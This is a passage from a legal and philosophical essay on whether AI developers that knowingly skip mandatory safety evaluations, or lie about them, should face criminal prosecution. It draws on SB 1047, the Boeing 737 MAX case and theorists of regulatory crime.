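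A half-truth is easier to recognise as deception. The company might publish a report that describes its bioweapons evaluation in detail and then states that no test of the new model revealed a dangerous capability. Both statements could be literally true if the company never ran the evaluation on that model, but almost every reader would conclude that the model had passed. Section 1001 covers half-truths when the speaker has a duty to tell the truth, and the state bans on misleading statements can apply even when each sentence is accurate on its own. If an executive had deleted the words "we did not run this evaluation" from a draft, that would be strong evidence that the company meant to mislead.

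In the most deceptive case, the company hides the gap from its auditor by putting a new date on an older model's results and telling staff not to mention the change. This kind of concealment doesn't require a false statement. The Justice Department's examples include moving inspection stamps and changing the numbers on bottles to hide that they had failed inspection.

But an auditor is a private firm, and section 1001 concerns the federal government. Freeman Law reports that, in the government's view, a person does not have to make the false statement directly to an official. The Justice Department has authorised prosecutions over false tax claims that people had prepared but not yet filed. By the same reasoning, lying to an auditor whose report was due to go to a federal agency might be a crime. That reasoning would not obviously extend to the Illinois audit, which state law requires. A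 legislature that relies on private auditors should therefore expressly forbid developers to lie to them.

### What a signature changes

Certification makes it much harder for a company to stay silent about a breach. If the law requires an officer to sign a yearly statement that the company has complied, a company that quietly skipped a test must admit it, refuse to sign, or lie.

California considered backing such a duty with the criminal law. Senator Wiener, who later wrote SB 53, introduced SB 1047 first. In its June 2024 version, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required developers of the largest models to submit an annual certification of compliance "under penalty of perjury", signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior. Within 30 days of releasing a model, developers would also have had to certify their testing methods and results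 under penalty of perjury.

Breaking the safety rules themselves carried a civil penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or up to 30% for a later violation. If the computing had cost $200 million, the maximum for a first violation would have been $20 million. The example company would have faced that penalty for openly skipping its evaluation, but an officer who knowingly certified that the company had run it could have gone to prison.

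Wiener removed the perjury clause in August 2024. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Center for AI Safety Action Fund, wrote in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that the revised bill "imposes no new criminal liability". The certifications became "statements of compliance", which would be subject to existing law on giving false documents to public agencies, so an officer who lied in one might still have committed a crime.

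The version the California Legislature passed later that month kept the signature requirement. It also required the signing officer to describe how they had checked the company's compliance, including which materials they had reviewed. But another August amendment limited civil penalties for developers to violations that caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The example company might have paid no penalty for openly skipping the test, because the state would have had to prove a danger that the test was meant to detect. The governor vetoed the bill, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024) noted.

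*Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026), a policy proposal from the developer of the Claude models, revived the idea of certification. Developers would certify each year to a government agency that they had complied with their own safety frameworks, and would face civil penalties for material misrepresentation. They would also face civil penalties for failing to conduct a required evaluation, even if they were honest about the failure.

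Anthropic wrote the proposal mainly for the US federal government. If a developer sent its certificate to a federal agency, section 1001 would ordinarily apply to anything in it that the signer knew to be false. Unless Congress made an exception, an executive who lied in the certificate could be prosecuted even if the AI law itself created no new crime and mentioned only civil penalties.

Certification also helps prove what a company knew. An officer who has signed a list of completed tests, and described how they checked it, will struggle to claim later that nobody told them a test was missing. But an officer who believed the two-day quiz was adequate would still not have lied. Officers can also protect themselves by relying on assurances from their staff, so it matters what the law requires officers to check.

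Certification changes little for the example company, though. Its chief technology officer could refuse to sign, or could sign a statement that openly recorded the missing evaluation. Refusing might be another breach but would not be deception.

### The 737 MAX and the lie to the regulator

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed less than five months apart in 2018 and 2019, killing all 346 people on board. On both flights, a software function called MCAS had pushed the nose down. Boeing had extended MCAS to slower flight, but the Federal Aviation Administration's Aircraft Evaluation Group, which decides the minimum training for pilots, had understood that it would operate only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres.

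In January 2021, prosecutors charged Boeing with one count of conspiracy to defraud the United States, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company*. This offence covers agreements to obstruct a federal agency's work by deceit, so prosecutors did not need to show that Boeing was after the agency's money or property. Boeing admitted that it had deceived the evaluation group through two of its technical pilots. Prosecutors agreed to defer the prosecution, and Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion.

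The charge against Boeing concerned deceiving the evaluation group, not designing a dangerous aircraft or killing anyone. Boeing would have been just as guilty if every 737 MAX had landed safely. Regardless of how many people died, the charge would have failed if Boeing had told the group everything and the group had approved the same training anyway.

Prosecutors had practical reasons to concentrate on the lie. The U.S. Department of Justice (2024) called the conspiracy count "the most serious readily provable offense" when Boeing agreed to plead guilty to it. A lie to an official is often documented in emails and forms, whereas recklessness is harder to prove because a jury has to judge engineering decisions. Indiana's prosecutors tried to prove recklessness against Ford over the Pinto and lost.

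The focus on deception also shaped what the government asked of Boeing afterwards. In 2024, the Justice Department decided that Boeing had broken the 2021 agreement by failing to run an adequate programme to prevent and detect violations of fraud law. A company can improve its fraud controls without making its aircraft safer, although an honest company is easier for a safety regulator to supervise.

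Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the guilty plea that Boeing and the government had negotiated. In 2025, they reached a new agreement, under which Boeing would pay $1.1 billion and take remedial action and the government would drop the charge, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit (2026). The government had argued that a jury might spare Boeing any further punishment, Fortune (2025) reported. O'Connor said that the new deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability", but that he had no authority to block it. The appeals court upheld his decision in March 2026, according to Insurance Journal (2026), and the case ended without a conviction more than five years after it began with Boeing's admission of deceit.

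Still, Boeing's lie to the evaluation group mattered. If the group's officials had known how MCAS worked, they might have required pilots to train for it.

### Should the open defier fare better?

Suppose two developers release equally capable models without the required evaluation. One publicly admits skipping it, and the other publishes invented results. If only deception is criminal, only the second company's executives risk prison, although both companies have exposed the public to an untested model.

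Punishing only deception seems backwards. A company that openly breaks a rule has shown that it will defy the law in full view of the authorities, and its rivals can see how small the fine is and do the same. A company that hides its breach at least doesn't publicize how small the fine is. If only deception is punished, lawyers can also advise clients that they will avoid prosecution for skipping a test as long as they disclose it in the report.

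Supporters of a deception requirement can rightly answer that the second company committed two wrongs and deserves a heavier penalty for the deception. But this does not show that the breach alone should never be a crime. A drunk driver who hits someone and flees deserves more punishment than one who stays to help, though staying does not excuse the drunk driving.

The better argument for leniency is that if open and hidden breaches carried the same penalty, a company that had already decided to skip a test would have a reason to hide it and hope to escape punishment. The law should therefore punish hidden breaches more severely. But it could do so either by fining open breaches and reserving prison for hidden ones, or by making both crimes with different maximum sentences.

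An open breach is also less dangerous than a deceptive one, because it gives the state a chance to act. If the example company announces that it has released an untested model, officials can demand the evaluation, warn the public or issue an emergency order within days. If the company invents the evaluation results instead, officials may learn the truth only after an attack.

An early warning is worth much less to officials who can only impose fines than to officials who can require corrective measures. The European AI Office can require such measures, but the penalty clause in California's SB 53 provides for fines, not for an order to withdraw a model.

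It also depends on whether anyone can still withdraw the model. If users reach it through the company's servers, the company can switch it off, run the six-week evaluation and then decide whether to restore access. Someone may have obtained dangerous instructions on the first day, but the company can stop later users from getting them.

Suppose instead that the company publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, for anyone to download. Thousands of people may have copies by the time officials read the announcement. Even SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", would not have covered those copies. It defined a full shutdown as stopping training and stopping the models and derivatives that the developer controlled.

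The company's honesty would still help somewhat, because government scientists could download the model, run the missing evaluation themselves and tell laboratories and health authorities what to prepare for. But nobody could undo the release, so admitting the breach on the same day would be a weak reason to treat the company more leniently than one that lied.

An announcement a month before the release would be far more useful, because officials could go to court or issue an emergency order while the company still had the only copy of the weights. A legislature could require every developer to tell the regulator, 30 days before publishing weights, which mandatory evaluations it had not completed. A developer that kept quiet would then be hiding something it had a duty to disclose, and one that gave a false answer would be lying to the government. A developer that gave honest notice and then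 published the weights despite an emergency order would still not have deceived anyone.

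## The argument that only independent wrongs should be crimes

People who would prosecute only fraud, recklessness and similar wrongs can agree that the example company broke the law and should pay heavily for it. They object to calling it a criminal. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. When a court convicts someone of a crime, the state publicly condemns them as a wrongdoer.
2. The state may condemn people in this way only for conduct that is morally wrong.
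3. Breaking a regulation is not in itself morally wrong.
4. A breach should therefore be a crime only if it is also an independent wrong, such as fraud or recklessly endangering people.

Under this argument, a company can commit a crime without deceiving anyone. Suppose the company's scientists had warned that the model could probably guide a novice through making a pathogen, and the chief executive released it anyway. That would recklessly endanger people, so the state could prosecute the company even if it had published the warning. The argument protects a company only when prosecutors can show that it knew about the rule but not that it knew about the danger.

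### What a conviction adds to a fine

The claim that a conviction condemns people owes much to the American law professor Henry Hart. In *The Aims of the Criminal Law* (1958), he looked for what separates crimes from civil wrongs and rejected the obvious candidates. Crimes injure society, but so do broken contracts and traffic accidents. Public officials prosecute crimes, but they also sue for civil penalties. Criminals lose money and liberty, but people who lose civil cases also pay money, and the state detains people awaiting deportation and witnesses who refuse to testify.

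Hart concluded that the only real difference was "the judgment of community condemnation" that comes with criminal punishment. He quoted another scholar's remark that a person may lose more money on the stock market than in a courtroom. A stock market loss, however, is not an official verdict on the investor's conduct. On this view, a one-dollar fine from a criminal court would condemn the example company in a way that a $300 million fine from the European Commission need not.

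Coffee (1991), in *Does "Unlawful" Mean "Criminal"?*, gave a practical reason for keeping civil and criminal law distinct. He argued that people obey the criminal law partly because they think its rules are legitimate, not only because they fear punishment. If the state uses convictions to enforce rules that people don't regard as moral, it may lose some of that obedience. Coffee thought the distinction had already nearly disappeared from American federal law. He didn't expect legislatures to restore it, but hoped judges would take it into account in sentencing.

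Other scholars deny that crimes share any such distinctive feature. The English lawyer Glanville Williams defined a crime as any act that criminal proceedings can follow. Horder (2014) defends this approach in *Bureaucratic 'Criminal' Law* and points out how old regulatory offences are. Magna Carta set standard measures for wine, ale and cloth, and medieval market courts could punish traders who ignored such standards. In the 19th century, Parliament created factory inspectors and market authorities, and judges consistently treated regulatory offences as real crimes, even when the only punishment was a fine. This history makes it hard to maintain that criminal courts have only ever dealt with grave moral wrongs.

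### Crimes without much stigma

Many modern offences carry little condemnation. Sayre's *Public Welfare Offenses* (1933) described a kind of crime, spreading since the late 19th century, in which the state could convict people of breaking regulations without proving a guilty mind. The penalties were usually minor. Justice Jackson wrote that lawmakers had, "whether wisely or not", started using prosecutions to make health and safety rules more effective, in a passage reproduced in the Heritage Foundation's *The Mistaken Belief That All Strict Liability Crimes Are Morally Objectionable*. If the state has long convicted people without seriously condemning them, it could presumably do the same to a company that skips a safety test.

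Hart conceded in a footnote that his account of conviction did not fit many modern regulatory statutes, but he objected that such statutes misuse the criminal law. One of his examples was a hotel porter who is treated as a criminal for carrying a guest's bag without knowing that it contains illegal whisky. The word "criminal" gets its force from crimes like murder and theft, and Hart thought that the state was exploiting that force when it applied the word to blameless people. The claim about condemnation is therefore partly a claim about what convictions ought to mean, so examples of convictions that mean less do not refute it.

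Hart also feared that the practice would weaken the condemnation that murderers and thieves deserve. Singer (1989) later called the growth of public welfare offences perhaps the prime example of the dilution of blame in criminal punishment. But both were commenting on the law and did not measure public opinion. It's hard to believe that people think less badly of murder because obstructing an egg inspector is also a crime in England. It is more plausible that regulatory convictions carry less stigma as they become more common. If companies are routinely convicted, executives may come to regard convictions as another business expense, and a prosecution for skipping a bioweapons evaluation would then achieve little that a fine could not.

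Public welfare offences are a poor precedent for sending executives to prison. Lawmakers could drop the requirement to prove fault largely because the penalties were small and a conviction carried little stigma. An AI offence on that model would add little to the civil penalties that California and New York have already enacted. Supporters of prosecution usually want the stigma and the threat of prison, so they have to show that the people they would convict deserve both.

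### Does the conduct have to be wrong?

If a conviction tells the public that someone did wrong, then convicting a person who did nothing wrong spreads an official falsehood about them and makes them suffer for it. This is the simplest defence of the claim that the state may condemn only wrongdoing.

The philosopher Douglas Husak developed a fuller theory in his book *Overcriminalization* (2008), which Green's *Is There Too Much Criminal Law?* describes as a "minimalist" conception of criminal law. Among other things, Husak holds that a criminal law must address a nontrivial harm or evil, cover only wrongful conduct, and impose only deserved punishment. According to a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he considers these limits internal to the criminal law, meaning that its own justification already depends on them. A legislature that claims its punishments are just can't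 easily reject the requirement that they be deserved.

Criminal law can also change what people regard as wrong. The Law Commission's *Criminal Liability in Regulatory Contexts* (2010), a consultation paper from the body that advises on law reform in England and Wales, gives the example of drink-driving, which was once widely tolerated but which most people now find unacceptable, partly because it was made a crime. The commission would therefore allow a legislature to criminalise conduct that people will rightly come to see as wrong. It added that criminalisation can't change attitudes to everything, and that if illegal parking carried at least 20 years in prison, people would despise the law rather than the drivers.

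Lawmakers who want to use the drink-driving example to justify changing attitudes among AI developers in the same way have to argue that releasing an untested model is already wrong and that the industry has not yet accepted this. Drink-driving was dangerous before anyone banned it, so the example shows only that people can fail to notice a wrong, not that the state may condemn harmless conduct to make people disapprove of it.

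Horder argues that companies can't suffer emotionally and have no dignity or autonomy to protect, so the objections to convicting a person who did nothing wrong are weaker when the defendant is a company. This is a good reply for companies, although blameless employees can still lose their jobs after a conviction. It doesn't help to justify prosecuting the chief executive, who can suffer and can go to prison. Convicting a company may also achieve less than convicting a person. The Law Commission doubted whether a conviction does much harm to the reputation of a multinational company, which, unlike a person, can merge or rebrand.

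### The Law Commission's test

The commission was worried that Parliament had been creating crimes almost out of habit. More than 3,000 had become law since 1997, and a single set of regulations on mad cow disease contained 103. Officials hardly used some of the new offences. One, employing illegal migrant workers, led to about one prosecution a year between 1998 and 2004.

To reduce the number of criminal offences, the Law Commission proposed reserving the criminal law for "seriously reprehensible conduct". A harm or risk would be serious enough only if an unlimited fine was necessary, or if a court could justifiably send a first offender to prison, and not just in extreme circumstances. Parliament would repeal minor offences wherever a civil penalty was likely to punish and deter equally well. New crimes would need an act of Parliament, so ministers could no longer create them by regulation.

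The commission also thought that the further conduct is from causing harm, the stronger the case is for requiring intention, knowledge, recklessness or dishonesty. It discussed people who sell firearms or medicines without a licence, whose conduct in most cases leads to harm only if somebody else freely decides to misuse the product or uses it badly. Skipping a bioweapons evaluation is similar, because nobody dies unless another person uses the model to build a weapon. The commission did not think people should ordinarily be prosecuted for carelessly failing to complete a bureaucratic task.

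The example company would probably still face criminal liability under this test, because it knew what it was doing and the evaluation was meant to prevent extreme harm. The commission named deliberate failure to comply with an obligation as one of the worst kinds of non-compliance, alongside fraudulently applying for a grant, and it did not require the offender to deceive anyone.

Yet the commission also insisted that a crime must involve "a harm-related moral failing, not just a breach of a rule", and opponents of prosecution can fairly quote that. This requirement is consistent with the rest of the paper if deliberately breaking a rule against serious risks counts as such a failing. But the commission did not explain whether it would still count if the particular breach put nobody at risk, as when a developer's untested model turns out to be harmless.

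The principle is also so general that people can use it to defend whatever they already do. In responses collected by the Law Commission (2015), Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which prosecutes employers over unsafe workplaces, agreed that the criminal law should be for the most serious offences. But it maintained that the existing health and safety laws, which make it a crime to run an unsafe workplace even if nobody gets hurt, already met that standard. Tombs and Whyte, in *Corporate or criminal?*, objected that the proposals would make it even harder to hold companies to account. According to the Law Commission, the government adopted some of the ideas in its guidance to departments, and the proposals on corporate liability went on hold.

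### Who chooses the defendants?

Even people who think a breach can be wrong may not trust the state to decide which breaches to prosecute. If a crime covers many more people than officials could charge, the officials have to select whom to prosecute, and they may choose to charge their critics.

Hart described a case from 1953 in which a commission of the American Bar Association had approved a model law that would have made all gambling a crime, including a friendly bet on an election. The drafters were especially frank. They acknowledged that this was unrealistic, but they wanted to leave professional gamblers no loopholes and relied on prosecutors to leave everyone else alone. Hart thought it immoral to let a prosecutor's private opinion decide who was really guilty, because a trial is meant to settle that question in public.

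Prosecutors could abuse a vague duty even though an AI offence would give them a few large companies to choose from rather than millions of offenders. If the law required "adequate" measures against catastrophic risk, an administration could search the files of a developer that had criticised it until it found a measure that an employee had considered inadequate. It could ignore similar files at a friendlier company. Executives might keep quiet just to avoid prosecution, since even an acquittal would come only after months of bad publicity and worried customers.

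Convenience, like politics, can distort these choices. The Law Commission noted that prosecutors may prefer to pursue small businesses because it is easier to prove that a director was involved.

Restricting the criminal law to independent wrongs would reduce this power less than one might expect. Fraud and false-statement laws are broad too, and a hostile prosecutor could search a developer's safety reports for a misleading sentence. Civil enforcement is also selective. California's Attorney General, who enforces SB 53, is elected in a partisan election. A criminal defendant at least has a jury and a higher standard of proof, though the threat of prison gives a corrupt official more leverage.

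Clear rules protect companies from selective prosecution better than a deception requirement does. If the offence were releasing a model without any bioweapons evaluation, outsiders could easily identify a rival that escaped prosecution for the same breach, because a company either ran an evaluation or did not. A legislature could also require the regulator to warn a company before anyone prosecutes it. Hart favoured warning people first and then prosecuting those who knowingly carried on. The commission suggested letting judges halt a prosecution until the regulator had tried civil measures. A warning lets a company avoid prosecution by complying, whoever is in power, but it would have to come before the company published the model's weights.

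### The executive order of May 2025

The Trump administration's *Fighting Overcriminalization in Federal Regulations*, an executive order signed on 9 May 2025, also expresses a fear of political prosecution. It says that federal regulations fill more than 175,000 pages and that probably nobody knows how many crimes they contain. It warns of "weaponization" by officials who could use obscure rules against people who did not know they were breaking them, and declares that "criminal enforcement of criminal regulatory offenses is disfavored."

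Taken alone, that sentence would support people who want only civil penalties for the example company, but the next one makes an exception. Prosecution is "most appropriate" for people who know, or "can be presumed to know", what a regulation requires and who "willingly choose not to comply, thereby causing or risking substantial public harm". The policy does not require them to have lied or committed any other crime.

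The example company meets most of this description, because its lawyers told it about the duty and it chose not to comply. Whether it risked substantial public harm depends on how dangerous the model was. Under the order, agencies should also consider other factors before they refer a case to the Justice Department, including how much the suspect stood to gain, whether it had specialised knowledge of the industry, and whether it knew its conduct was unlawful. All three count against a company that skipped a test on its own model to beat a competitor.

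A company with $10 billion in revenue is also not the kind of defendant the drafters set out to protect. They wrote of "everyday Americans" and complained that complicated rules favour large corporations, which can afford expensive lawyers.

Opponents of prosecution can reply that "risking substantial public harm" describes endangerment, which is an independent wrong. This is partly right. Someone who deliberately files a harmless form a day late would not fit the description, so the order does not support prosecuting every knowing breach. But people who know about the rule can fit the description without knowing about the risk. Suppose a developer sincerely believes that its model is safe, skips the evaluation and exposes the public to a serious danger. It may not have been reckless, since it was unaware of the danger, but it would still be among those the administration considers most suitable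 for prosecution.

On balance, the wording supports prosecuting willful breaches of serious safety duties. On strict liability, meaning liability without a guilty mind, it supports the opponents of prosecution, because the policy is to consider civil penalties instead.

But the order has limited force. It covers federal regulations with criminal penalties, not state laws such as SB 53. It exempts regulations on national security and defence, which might include some future rules about AI and biological weapons. It guides officials in choosing cases but doesn't advise Congress on which crimes to create. Defendants can't enforce it in court, and a later president could revoke it. It is mainly useful in this debate as evidence that people who strongly dislike regulatory crimes may still want to prosecute those who break important rules on purpose.

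### What is left when nobody is endangered?

The administration did not explain why choosing to break a rule should be blameworthy, and the example company's defenders can argue that it is not. They claim only that the regulation isn't what makes the conduct wrong, so they can accept that people who break regulations sometimes do wrong.

If the company released the same model, untested, the day before the law took effect, the public would face the same risk as it would a day later. The state can punish a reckless release for its recklessness, so it does not need to punish the breach. If the earlier release was innocent, it is hard to see how a new statute could make the same act morally wrong overnight.

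Thresholds raise the same problem. A developer must run the evaluation if it trains a model with slightly more than 10^26 operations, but may skip it if it uses slightly fewer. The law needs a line somewhere, but crossing this one makes no moral difference. The problem is even clearer under California's law, where a company can remove the duty by editing its own framework.

Only disobedience seems to separate the unlawful release from the lawful one, and people often disobey laws without doing anything wrong. Someone who crosses an empty street against a red light breaks a rule but wrongs nobody, and knowing about the rule doesn't seem to change that. Legislatures also make mistakes and give in to lobbying, so a ban is weak evidence that the banned act was wrong. A government may have good reasons to fine people who disobey, because rules are useless if everyone ignores them, but this would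 justify a penalty, not moral condemnation.

Hart accepted part of this. He wrote that purely regulatory crimes involve "no other moral value than that of respect for constituted authority", but he thought that this value was enough when people broke the law deliberately. He would let a legislature criminalize conduct that was innocent in itself when the person knew it was a crime or recklessly ignored that possibility. He held the same view about people who know that lawmakers have judged a risk to be excessive and take it anyway, even if they sincerely believe that the lawmakers are wrong. Although Hart did much to establish that a conviction is a moral judgment, he would therefore have let a legislature criminalize what the example company did.

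## Whether breaking a safety rule is wrong in itself

Hart thought that knowingly disobeying the law was wrong enough to punish. People who see no harm in crossing an empty street against a red light will want a better reason. The example company may have endangered people, treated its rivals unfairly, failed in a duty to its fellow citizens, or kept the public from learning something that the public had decided it needed to know. If any of these is true, opponents of prosecution can't rely on the premise that breaking a regulation is not in itself morally wrong.

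### What kind of danger is a missing test?

Criminal law can punish conduct that has hurt no one. Husak, in *The Nature and Justifiability of Nonconsummate Offenses*, calls an offence "consummate" if the conduct it forbids always causes harm, and points out that many crimes are not consummate.

In *Criminalizing Endangerment*, the legal philosopher R. A. Duff argues that people who endanger others are at fault for not caring enough about those they put at risk. Unlike attackers, who want to do harm and have failed if nobody suffers, they have no such aim and may be relieved when nothing happens. They can show this lack of care by leaving something undone. For example, Duff says that a person with an infectious disease does not endanger visitors merely by being ill, but does if he fails to take precautions he should take, such as isolating himself.

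A company creates an actual danger if it releases a model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen. It does something typically dangerous if releases of that kind often put people at risk, even if this one does not. It removes a safeguard if it takes away something that would have made harm less likely. Duff and Marshall (2015) explain in *‘Abstract Endangerment’, Two Harm Principles, and Two Routes to Criminalisation* that German traffic law separates actual from typical danger. Driving while unfit through drink carries up to one year in prison, or up to five years if the driver also endangers another person's life, limb or valuable property.

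By skipping the bioweapons evaluation, the company removed a safeguard. Skipping it can't make a harmless model dangerous, because the evaluation measures a model without changing it. It's also unclear whether releasing an untested model is typically dangerous, because nobody knows what share of untested models could help someone make a weapon.

As an invented example, suppose there is a 2% chance that the new model could give serious help to a novice, that the evaluation would detect 80% of such models, and that the company would hold back 90% of those detected. Skipping the evaluation would then more than triple the chance of releasing a dangerous model, from about 0.6% to 2%. But if the company would have ignored a bad result, the evaluation would have protected people only if someone else had acted on that result.

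Duff and Marshall give an example close to the company's position. A driver who rounds a blind corner on the wrong side of the road endangers the driver of any oncoming car. If the road is empty, he endangers nobody, but he has still risked doing so, and Duff and Marshall regard both cases as dangerous driving. The offence of reckless endangerment in the Model Penal Code, a template from which many American states have borrowed, likewise covers conduct that "places or may place" someone in danger of death or serious injury.

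The driver was at fault for going ahead without knowing whether a car was coming, even though the road was empty. One could object that the probability of a crash was therefore zero all along, but *The Ontological Problem of Risk and Endangerment in Criminal Law* (2011) argues that probability alone cannot account for most endangerment offences. The example company also went ahead without knowing, and it could have found out.

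Still, everyone knows that cars come round corners, while the company might say that it had no reason to expect a dangerous model. Its own framework is evidence against that claim, since a company that promises to check every model for bioweapons risk presumably thinks that one of them might fail the check.

The company could also argue that any harm would be the work of whoever built the weapon. Duff and Marshall discuss a person who leaves a gun and ammunition in a car, from which a thief might take them and shoot someone. They think people could have some responsibility for making it easier for others to do harm, but they expect disagreement about how far that responsibility goes. A sensible legislature will therefore write specific rules about who may own a gun and how to store it. Those rules will inevitably catch some people whose guns were safe, and a rule that requires a particular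 evaluation will likewise catch some developers whose models were safe.

### Are AI executives like drunk drivers?

In *Sam Altman is Driving Drunk, Let Him Face the Consequences*, the American economist Dean Baker (2026) compares the heads of AI companies to drunk drivers. Such drivers know they are making an accident much more likely, he writes, and "that is why we throw people in jail for it". Baker would apply the same standard to OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers that push ahead without appropriate safeguards, and he adds that they are endangering other people for money.

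The comparison to drunk driving is right about the motive. A developer that skips a safety test to beat a competitor risks other people's lives for its own benefit, just as a drunk driver does for his own convenience. The comparison also supports intervening before anyone is harmed, because the police can arrest a drunk driver before he hits anyone.

Baker focuses mainly on what happens after a disaster, such as his hypothetical case of an AI system that hacks into a city's traffic controls and causes fatal crashes. He wants companies to be fully liable for such harm and executives to fear prison, and he thinks state prosecutors could often use existing laws. He would welcome sensible regulation but doubts that the Trump administration's appointees would provide it. Under an approach based on harm, the example company would probably face no liability unless someone misused its model. A drunk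 driver who gets home safely has still committed a crime, so the comparison supports a stricter law than the one Baker defends in most of his essay.

The comparison with drunk driving fails in other respects. Skipping a test doesn't make a model worse in the way that alcohol makes a driver worse. The company is more like someone who drives a car without its compulsory brake inspection, when the brakes may be perfect. Governments can also estimate the effect of alcohol from decades of crash records, but they have no comparable records for untested models. And a drunk driver can cause a crash alone, whereas a model helps to make a weapon only if somebody uses it for that.

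The legal alcohol limit is a better comparison than drunkenness. Duff and Marshall point out that many people over the limit are unfit to drive. Some could drive safely but don't know it, so they take a risk, as the driver at the blind corner does. A few know, perhaps from tests, that the amount they drank does not affect them, and they endanger nobody. Lawyers often call their offence "abstract endangerment", and Duff used the phrase "implicit endangerment" in *Answering for Crime* (2007), but he and Marshall now think such labels are misleading because they suggest a danger that isn't there.

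At best, the example company is like the driver who could drive safely but doesn't know it. A developer that had already run a better test than the law requires would be like the driver who knows they can drive safely. If it is wrong for that developer to break the rule, the reason can't be danger.

### Unfairness to rivals

A company takes an unfair advantage if it breaks a reasonable rule that its competitors are obeying, gains from the breach, and relies on them to keep obeying. The example company gained six weeks. If its competitor spent those weeks running its own evaluation, the company benefited from the competitor's honesty.

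Unfairness to competitors is a real wrong, and it explains how breaking a safety rule can be wrong even if the model is harmless. But it is a weak reason for a criminal law about bioweapons. Competitors mostly lose money, which they could recover in a civil court. The unfairness also has little to do with safety. A company that ignored an expensive packaging rule would gain the same kind of advantage, and few people would want to imprison its managers. A research institute with no competitors could skip every required test without treating anyone unfairly.

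### A duty to fellow citizens

Duff and Marshall argue that breaking a safety rule is wrong because it breaches a duty that citizens owe one another. They begin with a state that wants to make driving safer. It could urge everyone to drive carefully, but careless people would ignore it, and careful people would still disagree about how much they could safely drink. It could publish recommendations, but drivers tend to overrate their own skill. So it sets fixed limits and allows no exception for people who think they can safely exceed them, because overconfident drivers would all claim it.

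An exceptionally good driver can drive safely above the speed limit, so the honest reason the state can give him for obeying it is that the system wouldn't otherwise restrain everyone else. Duff and Marshall argue that he has a duty to accept this if the rule is well designed to prevent harm and doesn't burden him unreasonably. They say that if he breaks it anyway, he wrongs his fellow citizens, which gives the state a good reason to make the breach a crime. They don't claim that people must obey every law.

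On this view, a regulation first makes the conduct wrong, and the criminal law then responds to that existing wrong. Opponents of prosecution had asked how a statute taking effect could make a previously innocent release immoral. Traffic law offers a partial answer, since driving on the right is innocent until a country decides that everyone should drive on the left.

An AI safety law can change the situation in a similar way. Before it takes effect, a developer that spends six weeks on an evaluation may lose its market to one that skips it. Afterwards, each developer can expect its competitors to spend the time too, so it loses much less by waiting. That makes it more reasonable to demand the evaluation and harder to excuse skipping it.

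The company might answer that a duty to obey requires too much deference. *Legal Obligation and the Criminal Law* (2020) makes a related criticism of theories of political obligation. It presents citizens as responsible for taking an active part in their criminal law, instead of merely obeying it. But a developer with expensive lawyers can take part by lobbying for a different test, asking for an exemption or challenging the rule in court. The example company did none of these and instead treated itself as exempt.

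California's law weakens this argument because the example company, not the public, chose the test that it skipped. The company did breach a public rule that developers must keep their promises or openly change them, but this is less serious than defying a legislature's decision that every large model needs a bioweapons evaluation.

Husak, the philosopher who wrote *Overcriminalization*, objects more generally to punishing people who break a rule safely. He suggests that such a crime is acceptable only if more than half of the people who commit it cause harm or create an unjustified risk. He concedes that the law can't always exempt people who know their conduct is safe, but, as Duff and Marshall quote him, this is "unfortunate and should be tolerated reluctantly". Duff and Marshall think he worries too much, because a court that convicts such a person of breaking a regulation does not accuse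 him of endangering anyone. They insist that the court must not base his sentence on a danger that prosecutors haven't proved.

Another of Husak's arguments, which Green recounts in his review of the book, is harder to answer. Suppose a state made it a crime to eat doughnuts. The freedom to eat doughnuts isn't especially valuable, so the state needs only a modest reason to discourage people from eating them, perhaps with a tax. But people have a far stronger interest in not being punished. Likewise, a developer's interest in launching six weeks early is slight compared with public safety, but its chief executive's interest in staying out of prison is not. A reason that justifies requiring the evaluation may therefore not justify imprisoning somebody who skips it.

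Duff and Marshall can accept this, because they claim only that the state has a good reason to criminalise such breaches, not that it should always do so. They accept that a separate system of non-criminal penalties might sometimes work better, although they would not want states to use one too readily. Their argument shows that breaking a well-designed safety regulation can be wrong, but not that the wrong is serious enough for prison.

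How serious it is to break a safety rule may depend on how much of the wrong the law created. Green (2015), in *Conceptual Utility of Malum Prohibitum*, argues that no real offence is wrong wholly in itself or wholly because the law prohibits it. An offence might be, say, 80% one and 20% the other. *The Moral Prerequisites of the Criminal Law*, by Lee and Sarch, gives the example of lying on an American tax form. Nobody could do that before the form existed, but the law only gave people a new way to commit the old wrong of lying.

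Releasing a possibly lethal product without checking it at all has also long been wrong, and the law only specifies how to check. But if the law requires a six-week evaluation and a company runs a six-day one of equal quality, the breach is wrong almost entirely because the law requires the longer evaluation.

### Leaving the public in the dark

A company can also do wrong, without lying to anyone, by preventing the public from learning how dangerous its product is. It does so if the public has legitimately decided that it needs certain information before people face a serious risk, and the company is in the best position to produce that information but knowingly fails to.

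Drink-driving law punishes a similar wrong. In England, a driver who refuses a breath test without a reasonable excuse commits an offence even if he is sober. He has not deceived anyone and may not have endangered anyone, but he has stopped the police from finding out whether he was fit to drive. If refusing were lawful, the drunkest drivers would have the strongest reason to refuse. Developers with the most worrying models likewise have the most to gain from skipping an evaluation if skipping it has milder consequences than failing it.

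Many traffic rules exist only so that officials can check whether people are obeying the others. For example, drivers have to produce a licence and proof that their car has passed its inspection. Duff and Marshall accept that breaking such a rule doesn't directly endanger anyone, but think the state can justify the rule if it makes the whole system easier to enforce and the burden is reasonable.

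The example company's public admission only partly makes up for the missing evaluation, because people know that a result is missing but not whether it would have been reassuring or alarming. The company would do better to give government scientists the model before release, with enough time to run the evaluation themselves. The public would then lose little or nothing, and the complaint against the company would nearly disappear.

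This argument mostly restates the civic duty, since the duty to produce this information comes from the law. Still, it helps explain why some regulations matter more than others. Much of the information governments demand is trivial, and a company that leaves a box blank on an annual form does little to weaken public oversight. But if officials don't know whether a model could help kill thousands of people, they can't decide whether to restrict it, prepare for an attack or leave it alone.

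The argument also depends on what the public has decided to find out. It is stronger in the European Union than in California, where a developer that never promised a bioweapons test can leave the public just as ignorant without breaking the law.

### Five hard cases

Changing the facts shows which of these explanations still apply.

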